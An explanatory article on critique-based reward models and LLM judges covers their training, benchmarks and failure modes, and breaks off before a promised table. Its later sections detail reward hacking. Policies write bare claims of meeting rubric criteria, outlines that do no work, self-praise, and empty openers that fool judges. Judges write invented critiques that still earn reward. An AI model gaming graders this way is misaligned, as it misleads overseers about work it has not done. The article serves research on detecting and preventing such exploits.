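# How reward models that rely on written critiques are gamed, and how critiques can be checked

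## Reward models, critiques and reward hacking

A reward model scores a language model's answers so that developers can train the language model on those scores or use them to pick its best answers. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for what it does, the language model being trained is called the policy, and the score is its reward. When a task has a checkable result, as arithmetic and much programming do, a few lines of code can assign the reward. Tasks such as giving medical advice or writing to a friend who has lost his job have no such check, so a model has to grade the answers.

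Many reward models now write a critique of an answer's merits and faults before they score it. Their designers wanted scores based on stated reasons that people can follow. But training pushes a policy towards whatever raises its score, and the policy can raise its score by changing what the critique says, even if the answer gets no better.

### From preferences to a score

The usual recipe, which the textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, starts from pairs. A person or a model produces two answers to the same prompt, and human raters choose the one they prefer. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra network on top that outputs one number. Training adjusts it until its numbers make the raters' choices as likely as possible under the Bradley–Terry model, a formula of 1952 for the outcome of pairwise contests:

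P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give each answer an even chance of winning, a lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) divides the difference in scores by a number that represents noise in the raters' choices; the larger this number is, the less a difference in quality affects which answer wins. Since only the difference enters the formula, adding ten to every score would not change the predictions, and a single score is meaningful only in comparison with another.

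Instead of pairs, some data sets contain labels, such as "correct" and "incorrect" or a score out of ten, and the reward model learns to predict the label. The raters also don't have to be people. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) lists language models, fixed rules and tools such as compilers among the other sources of reward. These are cheaper than human raters, but a reward model that learns from another model's choices also learns that model's mistakes.

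### How the score steers the policy

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm in work on critiques and rubrics, the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the reward model scores each answer. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of 16 in its experiments. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average from its score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. An update to the policy's parameters then makes the top answer more probable and the bottom one less probable. Over hundreds of these updates, whatever the high-scoring answers have in common becomes more frequent, whether it is good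 reasoning or a confident tone.

Many recipes also penalise the policy for drifting from the original model. Training then maximises the expected reward minus a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the original model's.

Best-of-N selection samples N answers from the policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. It does not change the policy, so it cannot produce an answer that the policy would never have written, but it can make rare answers common. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that how easily selection finds a rare flaw in the scorer depends on the number of samples and on how probable the offending answer was to begin with. Suppose one answer in a hundred has a feature that the reward model badly overrates. A hundred samples will include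 at least one such answer 63% of the time, and selection will then probably pick it.

### One answer, four graders

Suppose the prompt is "A train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 85 minutes. When does it arrive?" and the answer is "Eighty-five minutes is 1 hour 25 minutes, so the train arrives at 10:55." The correct time is 11:05. The answer reads well and converts the minutes correctly, but its addition is wrong.

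A scalar reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. If it gives an incorrect answer 1.3, it ranks the pair properly when it gives the correct answer to the same prompt 2.0, but not when it gives it 0.9. The scores don't show why the model ranked the answers as it did.

A judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade answers. The simplest kind returns only a verdict, which can be a score, an acceptance or rejection, or a preference between two answers. For the train answer it might return "reject", which a program converts into a reward of 0. Many judges are reference-free, meaning they grade without a known correct answer. A reference-free judge isn't given the correct time, 11:05, so it has to work out the time itself or grade the answer by how it looks.

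A critique-based reward model writes a critique of an answer and then scores the answer. For example, it might write "The conversion is right, but 9:40 plus 1 hour 25 minutes is 11:05, not 10:55" and then give a score of 2 out of 10. *MM-RLHF* (2025) proposes a design for models that handle images as well as text, in which one part of the network generates the critique and another computes the score from the prompt, the answer and the critique. Critic-RM and CLoud work similarly, with critiques that the reward model generated itself. In other designs, the model writes its verdict at the end of the text. The whole family is commonly called generative reward models, the term used in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

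A rubric judge grades against a list of weighted criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, see the attraction in feedback that people can inspect and in control over which qualities earn reward. In the scheme of Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the judge decides for each criterion only whether it holds. A criterion with a positive weight describes something a good answer has. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and an answer earns the credit by avoiding it. The reward is the credit earned, divided by the sum of all the weights with their signs ignored. A rubric for the train question could look like this:

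| Criterion | Weight | Holds? | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 11:05 as the arrival time | 5 | no | 0 |
| Converts 85 minutes to hours and minutes | 2 | yes | 2 |
| States the result in a full sentence | 1 | yes | 1 |
| Includes irrelevant material | −2 | no | 2 |

The reward is 5 out of 10, or 0.5. The judge has made no mistake. If half marks for a wrong arrival time seem too generous, the problem is the rubric's weights. This rubric also includes the correct time, so the judge can check the answer against it. Many criteria are vaguer. Yang and colleagues observe that generic ones such as "uses clear language" recur across prompts in training data, so a model that finds one easy way to satisfy them is rewarded wherever they appear.

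### Reward hacking and how to see it

Reward hacking is a gain in reward without the improvement that developers wanted the reward to measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, connect it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, high scores correlate with good answers. Even if the policy has no intention to cheat, strong optimisation then moves it towards kinds of answer that were scarce in the reward model's training data, where the score is least reliable.

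Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, then optimised a policy against a proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. This happened with both reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection. For best-of-N, the gold score follows the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and α and β depend on factors such as the proxy's size and the amount of data used to train it. The gold score therefore peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty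 acted much like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though they caution that this could depend heavily on the training settings.

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues ran a newer version of the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the permitted KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Under their theory, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

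Outside synthetic set-ups, nobody has the gold score, so researchers use a held-out judge, which is a judge or correctness check kept out of training and used only to audit it. A gap between the training judge's score and the held-out judge's may only reflect a difference in strictness, so the important question is whether the gap widens during training. If the training judge gives every answer 20 points too many, the gap stays at 20 points, the answers are ranked exactly as a fair judge would rank them, and the policy learns nothing bad from the extra points. Wahi makes this point about any constant offset. A fixed difference in strictness cannot explain a training score that climbs while the held-out score stalls or falls.

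Yang and colleagues show the pattern with rubrics. They trained a policy on medical questions and had two judges grade it every 20 steps on a separate benchmark. One was the cheap judge that supplied the training reward, and the other was a stronger judge that cost about 20 times as much, too expensive to grade every training answer. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. This growth, with the two scores moving in opposite directions, points to hacking. The initial 29 points could simply mean that the training judge was more lenient.

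Even so, a widening gap needs careful interpretation, partly because its size depends on the scales of the two scores. Wahi notes that an exploit the policy already had before training may never show up as a decline. The held-out judge also makes mistakes, and these can change as the policy's style changes, so Yang and colleagues also examined which criteria the training judge credited too freely. Mahmoud and colleagues audit with a panel of three strong models from different companies, but they do not treat the panel as ground truth. They also distinguish errors in applying the rubric from omissions in the rubric itself, which a single gap would combine. A held-out judge with the same rubric as the training judge can reveal the errors but not the omissions, so they use judges that grade without any rubric to find what the rubric leaves out.

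### True and false positives

For answers that are plainly right or wrong, two rates describe a judge better than an average score does. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Suppose a policy gives ten answers, four correct and six wrong, and the judge accepts three of the correct ones and two of the wrong ones. The true-positive rate is 3/4, or 75%, and the false-positive rate is 2/6, or 33%. Because the judge accepts five of the ten answers, the policy's accuracy appears to be 50% when it is actually 40%.

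After the policy is trained against this judge, four of ten new answers are again correct. The judge again accepts three of those, but it now accepts five of the six wrong ones. The false-positive rate has risen from 33% to 83% and the pass rate from 50% to 80%, while accuracy is still 40%. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) audits judges with a hidden check of the final answer, which neither the judge nor the training process can access. It defines a judge's discrimination as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. In the example, discrimination falls from 42 percentage points to −8, which means the judge is now slightly more likely to accept a wrong answer than a correct one.

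A judge's pass rate can also match the true accuracy even when the judge gets individual answers wrong. If four of ten answers are correct, a judge that accepts two of the correct ones and two of the six wrong ones has a 40% pass rate, but it has misjudged four answers.

Published false positive rates do not all use the same denominator. Mahmoud and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini, as a judge of medical criteria, agreed with their panel 82.9% of the time, with 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. These figures sum to 100%, so the false positives are a share of all judgements, including those on criteria that the answer did meet. Calculated this way, the false positive rate of the judge in the first ten-answer example is 20% rather than 33%.

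### From answer to critique, from critique to verdict

When a reward model writes a critique of an answer and then gives a verdict, either step can fail. The critique can misreport the answer by overlooking an error, such as the bad addition in the train example, or by naming a fault that isn't there. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the critique dwells on a minor point and misses the main flaw. The verdict can also rest on something other than the critique. For example, a model may pick the winner by length or style and then, according to Chen and colleagues, write judgements to support that choice.

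## How reward models learn to write critiques and score from them

Preference data records which of two answers raters preferred, but rarely why. A developer who wants a reward model to write critiques therefore has to find example critiques or train the model without them. CLoud, released in August 2024, learned from critiques supplied by a larger model. Critic-RM, from November 2024, learned from a filtered set of its own critiques. DeepSeek-GRM, from April 2025, learned largely by trial and error, with a reward for each correct verdict. This method has since become common.

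### The Bradley–Terry loss

An ordinary scalar reward model is the starting point. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the raters' actual choice:

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 when the preferred answer leads by one point and to 0.05 when it leads by three. It rises to 1.31 when the rejected answer leads by one. Because the curve flattens as the preferred answer's lead grows, most of the gradient comes from pairs that the model ranks wrongly or by a narrow margin.

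Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) point out in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* that a scalar reward model has to do all its reasoning in a single pass through the network. They designed their reward model, CLoud, to work through an answer in writing before scoring it.

### CLoud: critiques from a larger model

Language models produced almost all of the training data for CLoud. Ankner and colleagues took prompts from two public collections and had Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each. The much larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, rather than people, then chose the better answer and critiqued both.

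Training has three steps. First, the future reward model learns to reproduce the supplied critiques, given the prompt and the answer. Next, it writes its own critiques of the same answers, and these replace the supplied ones in the data. Finally, the researchers add a small network, called a reward head, that computes a score from the prompt, the answer and the self-generated critique. They train it together with the rest of the model on a combined loss:

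L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺, c⁺) − r(x, y⁻, c⁻)) + λ · L_text

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss with a critique c added to each answer. The second term, L_text, is the negative log-probability of the self-generated critiques, weighted by λ. It preserves the model's ability to write critiques and keeps it from overfitting to the scores.

The researchers train the reward head on CLoud's own critiques, although the larger model presumably writes better ones. They do this because the head has only CLoud's critiques to work with when CLoud is in use. When they trained the head on the larger model's critiques instead, average accuracy fell by 5.60 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter version and by 3.03 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

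None of the three steps checks the new critiques. By the final step they are fixed text, and the Bradley–Terry term adjusts only how the model scores an answer given its critique. If a critique names an error that isn't there but the preferred answer still gets the higher score, that term is small, and L_text still trains the model to write the same critique.

CLoud can also write several critiques of one answer and average their scores. Averaging over up to 16 critiques raised accuracy only on reasoning tasks, by at most 0.70 points. The gain was consistent only for problems with one- or two-step solutions, and accuracy on problems with longer solutions declined after eight critiques.

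### Critic-RM: filtering by agreement with the label

A larger model isn't always available, especially to a developer whose own model is already among the strongest. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, to write all the critiques for its own training. The system, Critic-RM, starts from pairs of responses with preference labels. Most of the labels came from people, and the researchers added synthetic pairs for mathematics and safety.

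The model writes ten critiques of each answer, and each critique ends in a score from 1 to 10. Yu and colleagues keep a pair of answers in the training data only if the preferred answer's mean score is higher than the rejected answer's, because they reason that good critiques should agree with human preferences. This filter removes whole pairs, not single critiques. If nine critiques give the rejected answer 3 and one gives it 9, the mean is 3.6, and the whole pair stays, including the critique that gave the 9, as long as the preferred answer averages more than 3.6.

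A second stage refines the critiques that remain. In one variant, the model reads all ten and writes summaries, which are meant to keep common and reasonable points and drop isolated mistakes. In the other, it grades each critique from 1 to 10 and keeps the best two. Because the same model wrote the critiques, it may well miss its own mistakes when grading them.

Joint training follows. Yu and colleagues treat the critique as a hidden step between the answer and the score, and a standard inequality then splits the training loss into two parts. One is the Bradley–Terry loss, with critiques included. The other is the critique loss, which in practice is the average negative log-probability of the retained critiques, so the model learns to imitate them. A weight λ(t) that changes with the training step t balances the two:

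L = λ(t) · L_critique + (1 − λ(t)) · L_preference

Critique writing and scoring need different amounts of training. Training on several different critiques of the same answer improves critique writing, whereas the score tends to overfit after more than one pass through the data. Critic-RM makes two passes. In the first, λ(t) is 1 and the model learns only to write critiques. In the second, λ(t) falls steadily from 1 to 0.1, so by the end the preference loss has nine-tenths of the weight. Accuracy was lower with a constant weight, and also when the model learned to score first and write critiques later. Training on all the pairs without the filter also did poorly, especially on difficult chat prompts.

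### DeepSeek-GRM: principles, critiques and votes

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model from DeepSeek and Tsinghua University that grades entirely in text instead of using a reward head. Given a prompt and one or more answers, it writes principles, which are criteria for judging answers to that prompt. It then critiques the answers based on those principles and gives each one a score from 1 to 10, which a program extracts from the text.

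An early experiment suggested that the choice of principles matters. Gemma-2-27B, the base model for the researchers' main version, picked the better answer in 59.1% of difficult chat pairs without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with a filtered set from GPT-4o. The filter kept only principles that had led GPT-4o to the labelled answer, so 68.0% is something of a best case. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own unfiltered principles.

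Training begins with fine-tuning on filtered outputs. The model grades each set of answers several times, and the researchers discard every output that doesn't score the labelled best answer highest. They also drop sets that the model grades correctly every time, because these are too easy. For sets that the model keeps getting wrong, they sometimes tell it the best answer in advance. Critiques written with this hint sometimes take shortcuts, particularly on reasoning tasks, and the researchers see this as a reason to add reinforcement learning.

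In the reinforcement learning stage, GRPO trains the reward model as the policy. Each output receives a reward of +1 if it gives the labelled best answer the strictly highest score or, when there is only one answer, if its score matches the label. Otherwise the reward is −1. The principles and critiques affect the reward only through the final scores. Without the first stage, reinforcement learning still raised average accuracy from 66.1% to 68.7%.

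Once trained, DeepSeek-GRM can grade the same answers many times and add up the scores. With 32 samples, an answer's total lies between 32 and 320, which allows much finer distinctions than a single score out of 10. The model writes a separate set of principles for each sample, and the researchers shuffle the answers each time to avoid favouring a position. To remove poor samples, they trained a second, scalar reward model (the meta RM) and counted only the half of the samples that it rated highest. The meta RM is supposed to recognise correct principles and critiques, but its training labels are based only on whether the final scores put the right answer first.

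Liu and colleagues also tested voting with their own version of CLoud. Voting over eight samples raised its average accuracy by 0.3 points, compared with 2.7 for DeepSeek-GRM. They attributed the small gain to CLoud's scores, which varied little even when the critiques changed a lot. If so, the critiques may have had little influence on the scores.

### Reinforcement learning on the verdict alone

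The verdict-only reward, as defined in *R-Align* (2026), is 1 if the judge's verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. It needs no example critiques, so developers can train on any pairs of answers in which the better one is known, including pairs they create themselves.

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta (2025), in *J1*, trained a judge on 22,000 pairs of answers built without human labels. For mathematics, they paired a correct solution with one that reached the wrong result. For ordinary chat, they had a model distort the user's request and answer the distorted version, then used that as the worse answer to the original request. The judge reasons in writing, names the better answer and receives a reward of 1 if it is right. Because judges often favour whichever answer comes first, it receives a further reward only if its verdict is correct in both orders. The same pairs can train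 a judge that sees only one answer at a time. That judge scores the two answers separately and receives the reward if the better one gets the higher score.

Other papers adopted the recipe around the same time or later. *JudgeLRM* (2025) trains a judge to reason step by step and then score two answers from 1 to 10, with a reward for the outcome. *JURIST* (2026) applies the idea to code, where running the candidate programs on test cases shows which selection is correct, and it lists not needing labelled reasoning as an advantage. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes how the shopping company Shopee used a reward model of this kind to train a policy with on the order of a hundred billion parameters. Where a reference answer exists, the policy gets a reward of 1 if the reward model judges its answer at least as good as the reference, and 0 if not. Anything the reward model learned to overlook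 can then affect the policy.

### What the accuracy figures measured

Most of these projects report results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the better answer.

| Reward model | Benchmark | Compared with | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLoud, 8B | RewardBench | scalar reward model, same base | 4.65 |
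| CLoud, 70B | RewardBench | scalar reward model, same base | 5.84 |
| Critic-RM, 70B | RewardBench | scalar reward model, same data (86.4%) | 3.2 to 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | average of four | scalar reward model, same base (68.6%) | 1.3 |
| J1, 8B | RewardBench | its base model as a judge (69.5%) | 16.2 |
| J1, 70B | RewardBench | its base model as a judge (85.4%) | 7.9 |

The gains in this column are not comparable with one another. J1's baseline is a model with no training as a judge, which is easier to beat than a trained reward model. Whitehouse and colleagues also used RewardBench to decide which version of J1 to keep. On PPE, a benchmark they did not use for that choice, J1 gained 4.3 and 3.8 points over the same baselines. Yu and colleagues report Critic-RM's improvement as a relative gain of 3.7% to 4.7%. Its accuracy rose from 86.4% to 89.6% with summaries (3.2 points) and to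 90.5% with ranking (4.1 points).

CLoud's advantage shrank when other groups rebuilt it. With Yu and colleagues' data and base model, it scored 87.6% on RewardBench, 1.2 points above the scalar reward model, and in Liu and colleagues' version the difference was 0.3 points. A critique probably helps, but how much depends on the data and the base model, and the original gain of 5.84 points looks like the high end of the range. Critic-RM's strongest result may be that it scored about 87.6% with a tenth of the labelled training data, more than the scalar reward model scored with all of it.

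Voting over 32 samples raised DeepSeek-GRM's score from 69.9% to 71.0%, and adding the meta RM raised it to 72.8%, above GPT-4o's 71.3%. Both methods required 32 written evaluations for every set of answers. DeepSeek-GRM's advantage did not extend to PPE's correctness pairs, which come from tasks with checkable results. It scored 59.8% on them without voting, compared with 66.7% for the scalar reward model.

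The 2024 figures are out of date, and newer models have overtaken DeepSeek-GRM too. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) compares reward models on five benchmarks. The 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM averages 65.2%, while the paper's own Mix-GRM, which writes its evaluations and was trained on only 9,000 examples, averages 75.1%. Skywork-Reward-8B, a scalar model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, does slightly better at 76.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2, a general-purpose model for which the paper lists no reward-model training, is well ahead of all three at 86.4%. Developers can now choose a judge from prompted general-purpose models, dedicated judges trained by reinforcement learning, and scalar models that write no critiques.

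### Two critiques, one verdict

All these figures count verdicts, and a correct verdict can follow from a false critique. Take the train question again. Answer A is the earlier one, which converts the 85 minutes correctly but gives the arrival as 10:55. Answer B gives the correct time, 11:05, and the label prefers B. Here are two critiques of answer A:

- **Accurate:** "The conversion is right, but the addition is wrong: the train arrives at 11:05. 3 out of 10."
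- **Invented:** "The answer converts 85 minutes to 1 hour 15 minutes, which is wrong. 3 out of 10."

The second critique describes an error that isn't in answer A and misses the real one. But if answer B gets 8 out of 10, both critiques lead to the same correct preference.

Critic-RM's filter compares the mean scores. Suppose that five of the ten critiques of answer A are accurate and five are invented, all with a score of 3, while the critiques of answer B average 8. The pair passes with all ten critiques of answer A, and it would pass even if all ten were invented. Only the refinement stage could remove the false ones, and it relies on the model's own judgment of them because the label provides no further information.

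A verdict-only reward gives the same result. Suppose a judge produces four outputs for this pair. One contains the accurate critique and prefers B, one contains the invented critique and prefers B, and two prefer A. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO assigns advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update therefore makes the invented critique more probable, just as it does the accurate one. DeepSeek-GRM's rewards of +1 and −1 yield identical advantages, because the algorithm rescales them. If all four outputs preferred B, every advantage would be zero and the reward wouldn't correct any invented critiques. J1 requires a correct verdict in both orders, but that doesn't help if the judge invents the same error both times.

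Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, state the point in general form. Averaged over everything a judge might write, the expected verdict-only reward equals the probability of the correct verdict:

E[reward] = P(correct verdict | prompt, answers)

The reward formula has no term for the critique. If two judges are each right 80% of the time, both have an expected reward of 0.8, even if one mostly reports real errors and the other mostly invents errors.

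Training that rewards only the verdict can still improve critiques indirectly. Suppose accurate critiques lead to the correct verdict 90% of the time and invented ones 60%. Accurate critiques then receive more reward on average, so training favours them. This effect is weakest on pairs where the better answer is easy to recognise from its style or final line, because the model will reach the right verdict whatever its critique says.

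A reward model can prefer the right answer while its critique contains mistakes, as in an example that Yu and colleagues print to show Critic-RM's strengths. The prompt asks for a time when "you" had to make a difficult decision, and both answers tell an invented story about work as a project manager. Critic-RM correctly scores the first higher, by 0.97 to 0.07, while CLoud and the scalar model score the second higher. Its critique makes a fair objection that the second story is about solving a problem rather than making a decision. But it also faults that story for being fictional, which is equally true of the first. And it finds no inconsistencies in the first story, in which the team misses its deadline, extends it and finishes "on time". Because the preference matches the label, comparing the two would not reveal these mistakes.

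### Rewards that also depend on the critique

Several successors published in 2026 therefore keep the verdict in the reward and add a condition on the critique. *R-Align* gives a reward of 1 only if the verdict is correct and a second model also accepts the critique, so the invented critique of answer A should receive 0. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies the reward for the verdict by a separate reward for the reasons given. Wang and colleagues reward similarity to human-written critiques, as measured by GPT-5-mini. They also train a model to predict this similarity score, which extends the method to pairs without a human critique. *EnGRICH* (2026) also uses human critiques. If all of the model's sampled assessments of a pair reach the wrong verdict, the model revises one of them using a rubric.

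*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* addresses an earlier step, the choice of criteria. Its judge writes a rubric before comparing the answers. It learns from a copy of itself that is also given an expert's rubric for the prompt and a note of which answer each criterion favours.

However, a critique can be sound without resembling the reference, and Sun and colleagues don't use one. They use two models to collect eight judgements of each pair of answers, then break each critique into separate claims. Automated checks estimate whether the claims have support, cover the important differences between the answers and justify the verdict. In the train example, these checks should find that answer A never mentions 1 hour 15 minutes. When the eight judgements disagree on the verdict, the researchers pair the best correct judgement with the worst incorrect one for training. When all eight are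 correct, the label can't be used to rank them, so the researchers pair the best-supported judgement with the worst-supported one if the gap is large enough. About 3,000 of the 8,000 training pairs are of this second kind.

For a direct comparison, Sun and colleagues also trained judges from the same source data on verdict correctness alone. With the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, training that also took the critique into account raised accuracy from 73.5% to 76.2% on RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle errors and misleading style. Accuracy rose from 48.3% to 52.0% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions and here required the correct verdict with the two responses shown in both orders. The 8-billion-parameter J1 scores 73.4% and 42.0% on the same two tests, but it has a different base model. Better critiques and better verdicts can evidently go together. But the checks rely on language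 models and can inherit their errors. Sun and colleagues also caution that a well-supported critique need not reflect how the judge reached its verdict.

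## Answers that assert their own correctness or misdirect the judge

An answer can include an assessment of itself, such as a closing remark that it meets every requirement, and a judge that accepts the remark without checking it will reward work the policy hasn't done. Suppose an answer to the train question consists only of a statement that it has converted the minutes and given the correct arrival time. It contains no conversion and no time, so under the rubric it deserves only the 2 points out of 10 for avoiding irrelevant material. A judge that accepts the statement awards all 10, twice what the answer with the faulty addition received.

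### Claims of compliance in place of content

In *OPD Before RL* (October 2026), Wang, Shi and colleagues measured how common such claims can become. They compared two ways of preparing a small model for reinforcement learning with rubrics. Both use a larger model as a teacher, and only the teacher sees the rubric for each question. In supervised fine-tuning, the teacher writes complete answers and the small model learns to reproduce them. In on-policy distillation, the small model writes the answers itself and learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at each token. After either warm-up, the small model becomes the policy that GRPO trains on the rubric reward.

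The judge during this training, Qwen3-32B, received the question, the answer and the weighted criteria, and returned only true or false for each criterion. It wrote no critique, so the experiment cannot show whether a critique would have helped.

After 600 steps of reinforcement learning on scientific and technical questions, the researchers searched the policies' answers for keywords and phrases that refer to a rubric or describe the answer's own correctness, structure or length. They then had Qwen3-32B regrade the flagged answers and told it to give no credit for such claims alone. The other answers kept their scores.

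| Warm-up | Answers flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

In the first row, 3,082 of 4,096 answers were flagged. Only flagged answers could lose points, so they lost an average of 0.57 each, more than half of the full score. One prompt asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The fine-tuned policy's answer stated that it presented the derivation, that it was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the criteria, and the judge gave it 1.0. The distilled policy's answer, which contained actual formulas, got 0.648.

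The inflated scores also weakened the training signal. For 41.2% of the prompts, all eight of the fine-tuned policy's answers received full rubric credit, so the rubric scores could not make GRPO favour a real derivation over a claimed one.

The second row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 1.7% of the distilled policy's answers were regraded and its average could hardly have changed, however harsh the new instructions were. A fairer comparison uses a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, which graded every answer to 500 held-out questions and also withheld credit for bare claims. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.815 after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 0.829 after distillation and reinforcement learning. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.682 and 0.735. Distillation still scores higher, but by 0.014 and 0.053 rather than 0.485. Its advantage therefore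 seems real, but the size depends heavily on the judge and on which answers it grades. Some of the difference may be because GPT-4o-mini was told to remove credit only when it was highly confident that an answer had substituted a claim for content.

### Where the claims may have come from

Wang and colleagues suspect that the habit of claiming compliance came from the teacher's answers. The teacher saw the rubric and was told to maximise the score, so it may have added such claims to otherwise substantial answers. A student that copies whole answers would copy the claims too, and reinforcement learning would then make them more frequent whenever the judge mistook them for evidence. Distillation doesn't train the student to reproduce complete teacher answers, so it may be less likely to pass on the habit.

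The researchers offer this as a possibility. The teacher's instructions also prohibited any mention of the rubric or the scoring, so any imitated claims would probably have been less direct, such as remarks about how complete an answer is. Training a student on the same teacher answers with the claims deleted would test this possibility directly.

In a second run, the teacher was asked to write a complete answer using the rubric, with no instruction to maximise its score. The resulting policy learned to write outlines that told the reader what to discuss or provide. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss the performance implications, but did neither itself. The judge gave this answer 30 points out of 30. By step 896, a search for lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of answers, and regrading lowered the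 average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The search also catches legitimate advice, so not every flagged answer was an exploit. Still, changing the teacher's instructions seems to have changed the exploit without removing the weakness in the judge, which gave answers credit for mentioning a topic.

### Making the judge quote its evidence

The regrading prompt also required the judge to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. A program then removed credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer. In the version for GPT-4o-mini, each quotation had to match the cited line of the answer exactly. Criteria about the answer as a whole, such as its organisation, were exempt because no single line could show that they were met.

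Almost all of the correction came from the judge. Its regrading alone lowered the fine-tuned policy's score from 0.830 to 0.422, and the program's check lowered it only slightly further, to 0.404. This makes sense because a claim of correctness is part of the answer's text, so quoting it passes an exact-match check just as quoting a derivation would. The judge has to recognise that the quoted sentence supports nothing. The instruction to ignore bare claims and the requirement to quote were introduced together, so it is unclear which of them helped the judge.

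The result shows that Qwen3-32B could often recognise empty claims when prompted to look for them. However, Wang and colleagues used quoted evidence only to regrade and evaluate answers, not as the training reward. A policy trained on such a reward might learn to write sentences that are easy to quote and look like evidence. A quotation also doesn't prove that the quoted text is right. A judge could quote "the train arrives at 10:55" as support for the criterion "gives an arrival time" even if that time is wrong.

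### Rules against self-praise

Other developers saw the same behaviour earlier and changed what earns reward to discourage it. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, a 2025 paper by Zenan Huang and colleagues, reports that in early training runs the model opened answers by flattering the user and praised the quality of its own answers. The researchers then added a rubric that penalises both, and used it in later runs. *AdvancedIF*, by Yun He and colleagues, also reports that a policy trained on instruction-following rubrics included self-evaluations in its answers, and adds criteria to discourage them.

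Kimi K2, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compares its own answers using several rubrics, according to its 2025 technical report. To prevent reward hacking, one set of rules forbids opening compliments and any sentence that explains why the answer is good or how it fulfils the request. The report acknowledges that because these rules also discourage disclaimers and hedging, they can favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous.

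Rules of this kind target wording that developers have already seen. They would probably catch an answer that praises itself, but the outlines in the second run of *OPD Before RL* contained instructions rather than praise. A ban also relies on a judge to tell empty claims from useful ones, such as a note that the writer checked a result by substituting it back into the equation.

### Openers with nothing after them

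Some answers earn credit without making any claim. Zhao, Liu and colleagues found this when a training run collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (July 2025). They were training a 7-billion-parameter policy with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the original model rose sharply despite a KL penalty. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its answers were the same short phrase, which introduced reasoning that never followed. The judge accepted about 90% of the policy's answers.

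This judge had the correct answer and only needed to check whether the policy's final answer matched it, yet it accepted texts that contained no final answer.

To find out how widespread the failure was, the researchers submitted ten such texts as answers to questions from five benchmarks. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and six were openers in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None of them answers a question, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table gives each judge's average false-positive rate over all texts and benchmarks, and its highest rate for any one text on any one benchmark.

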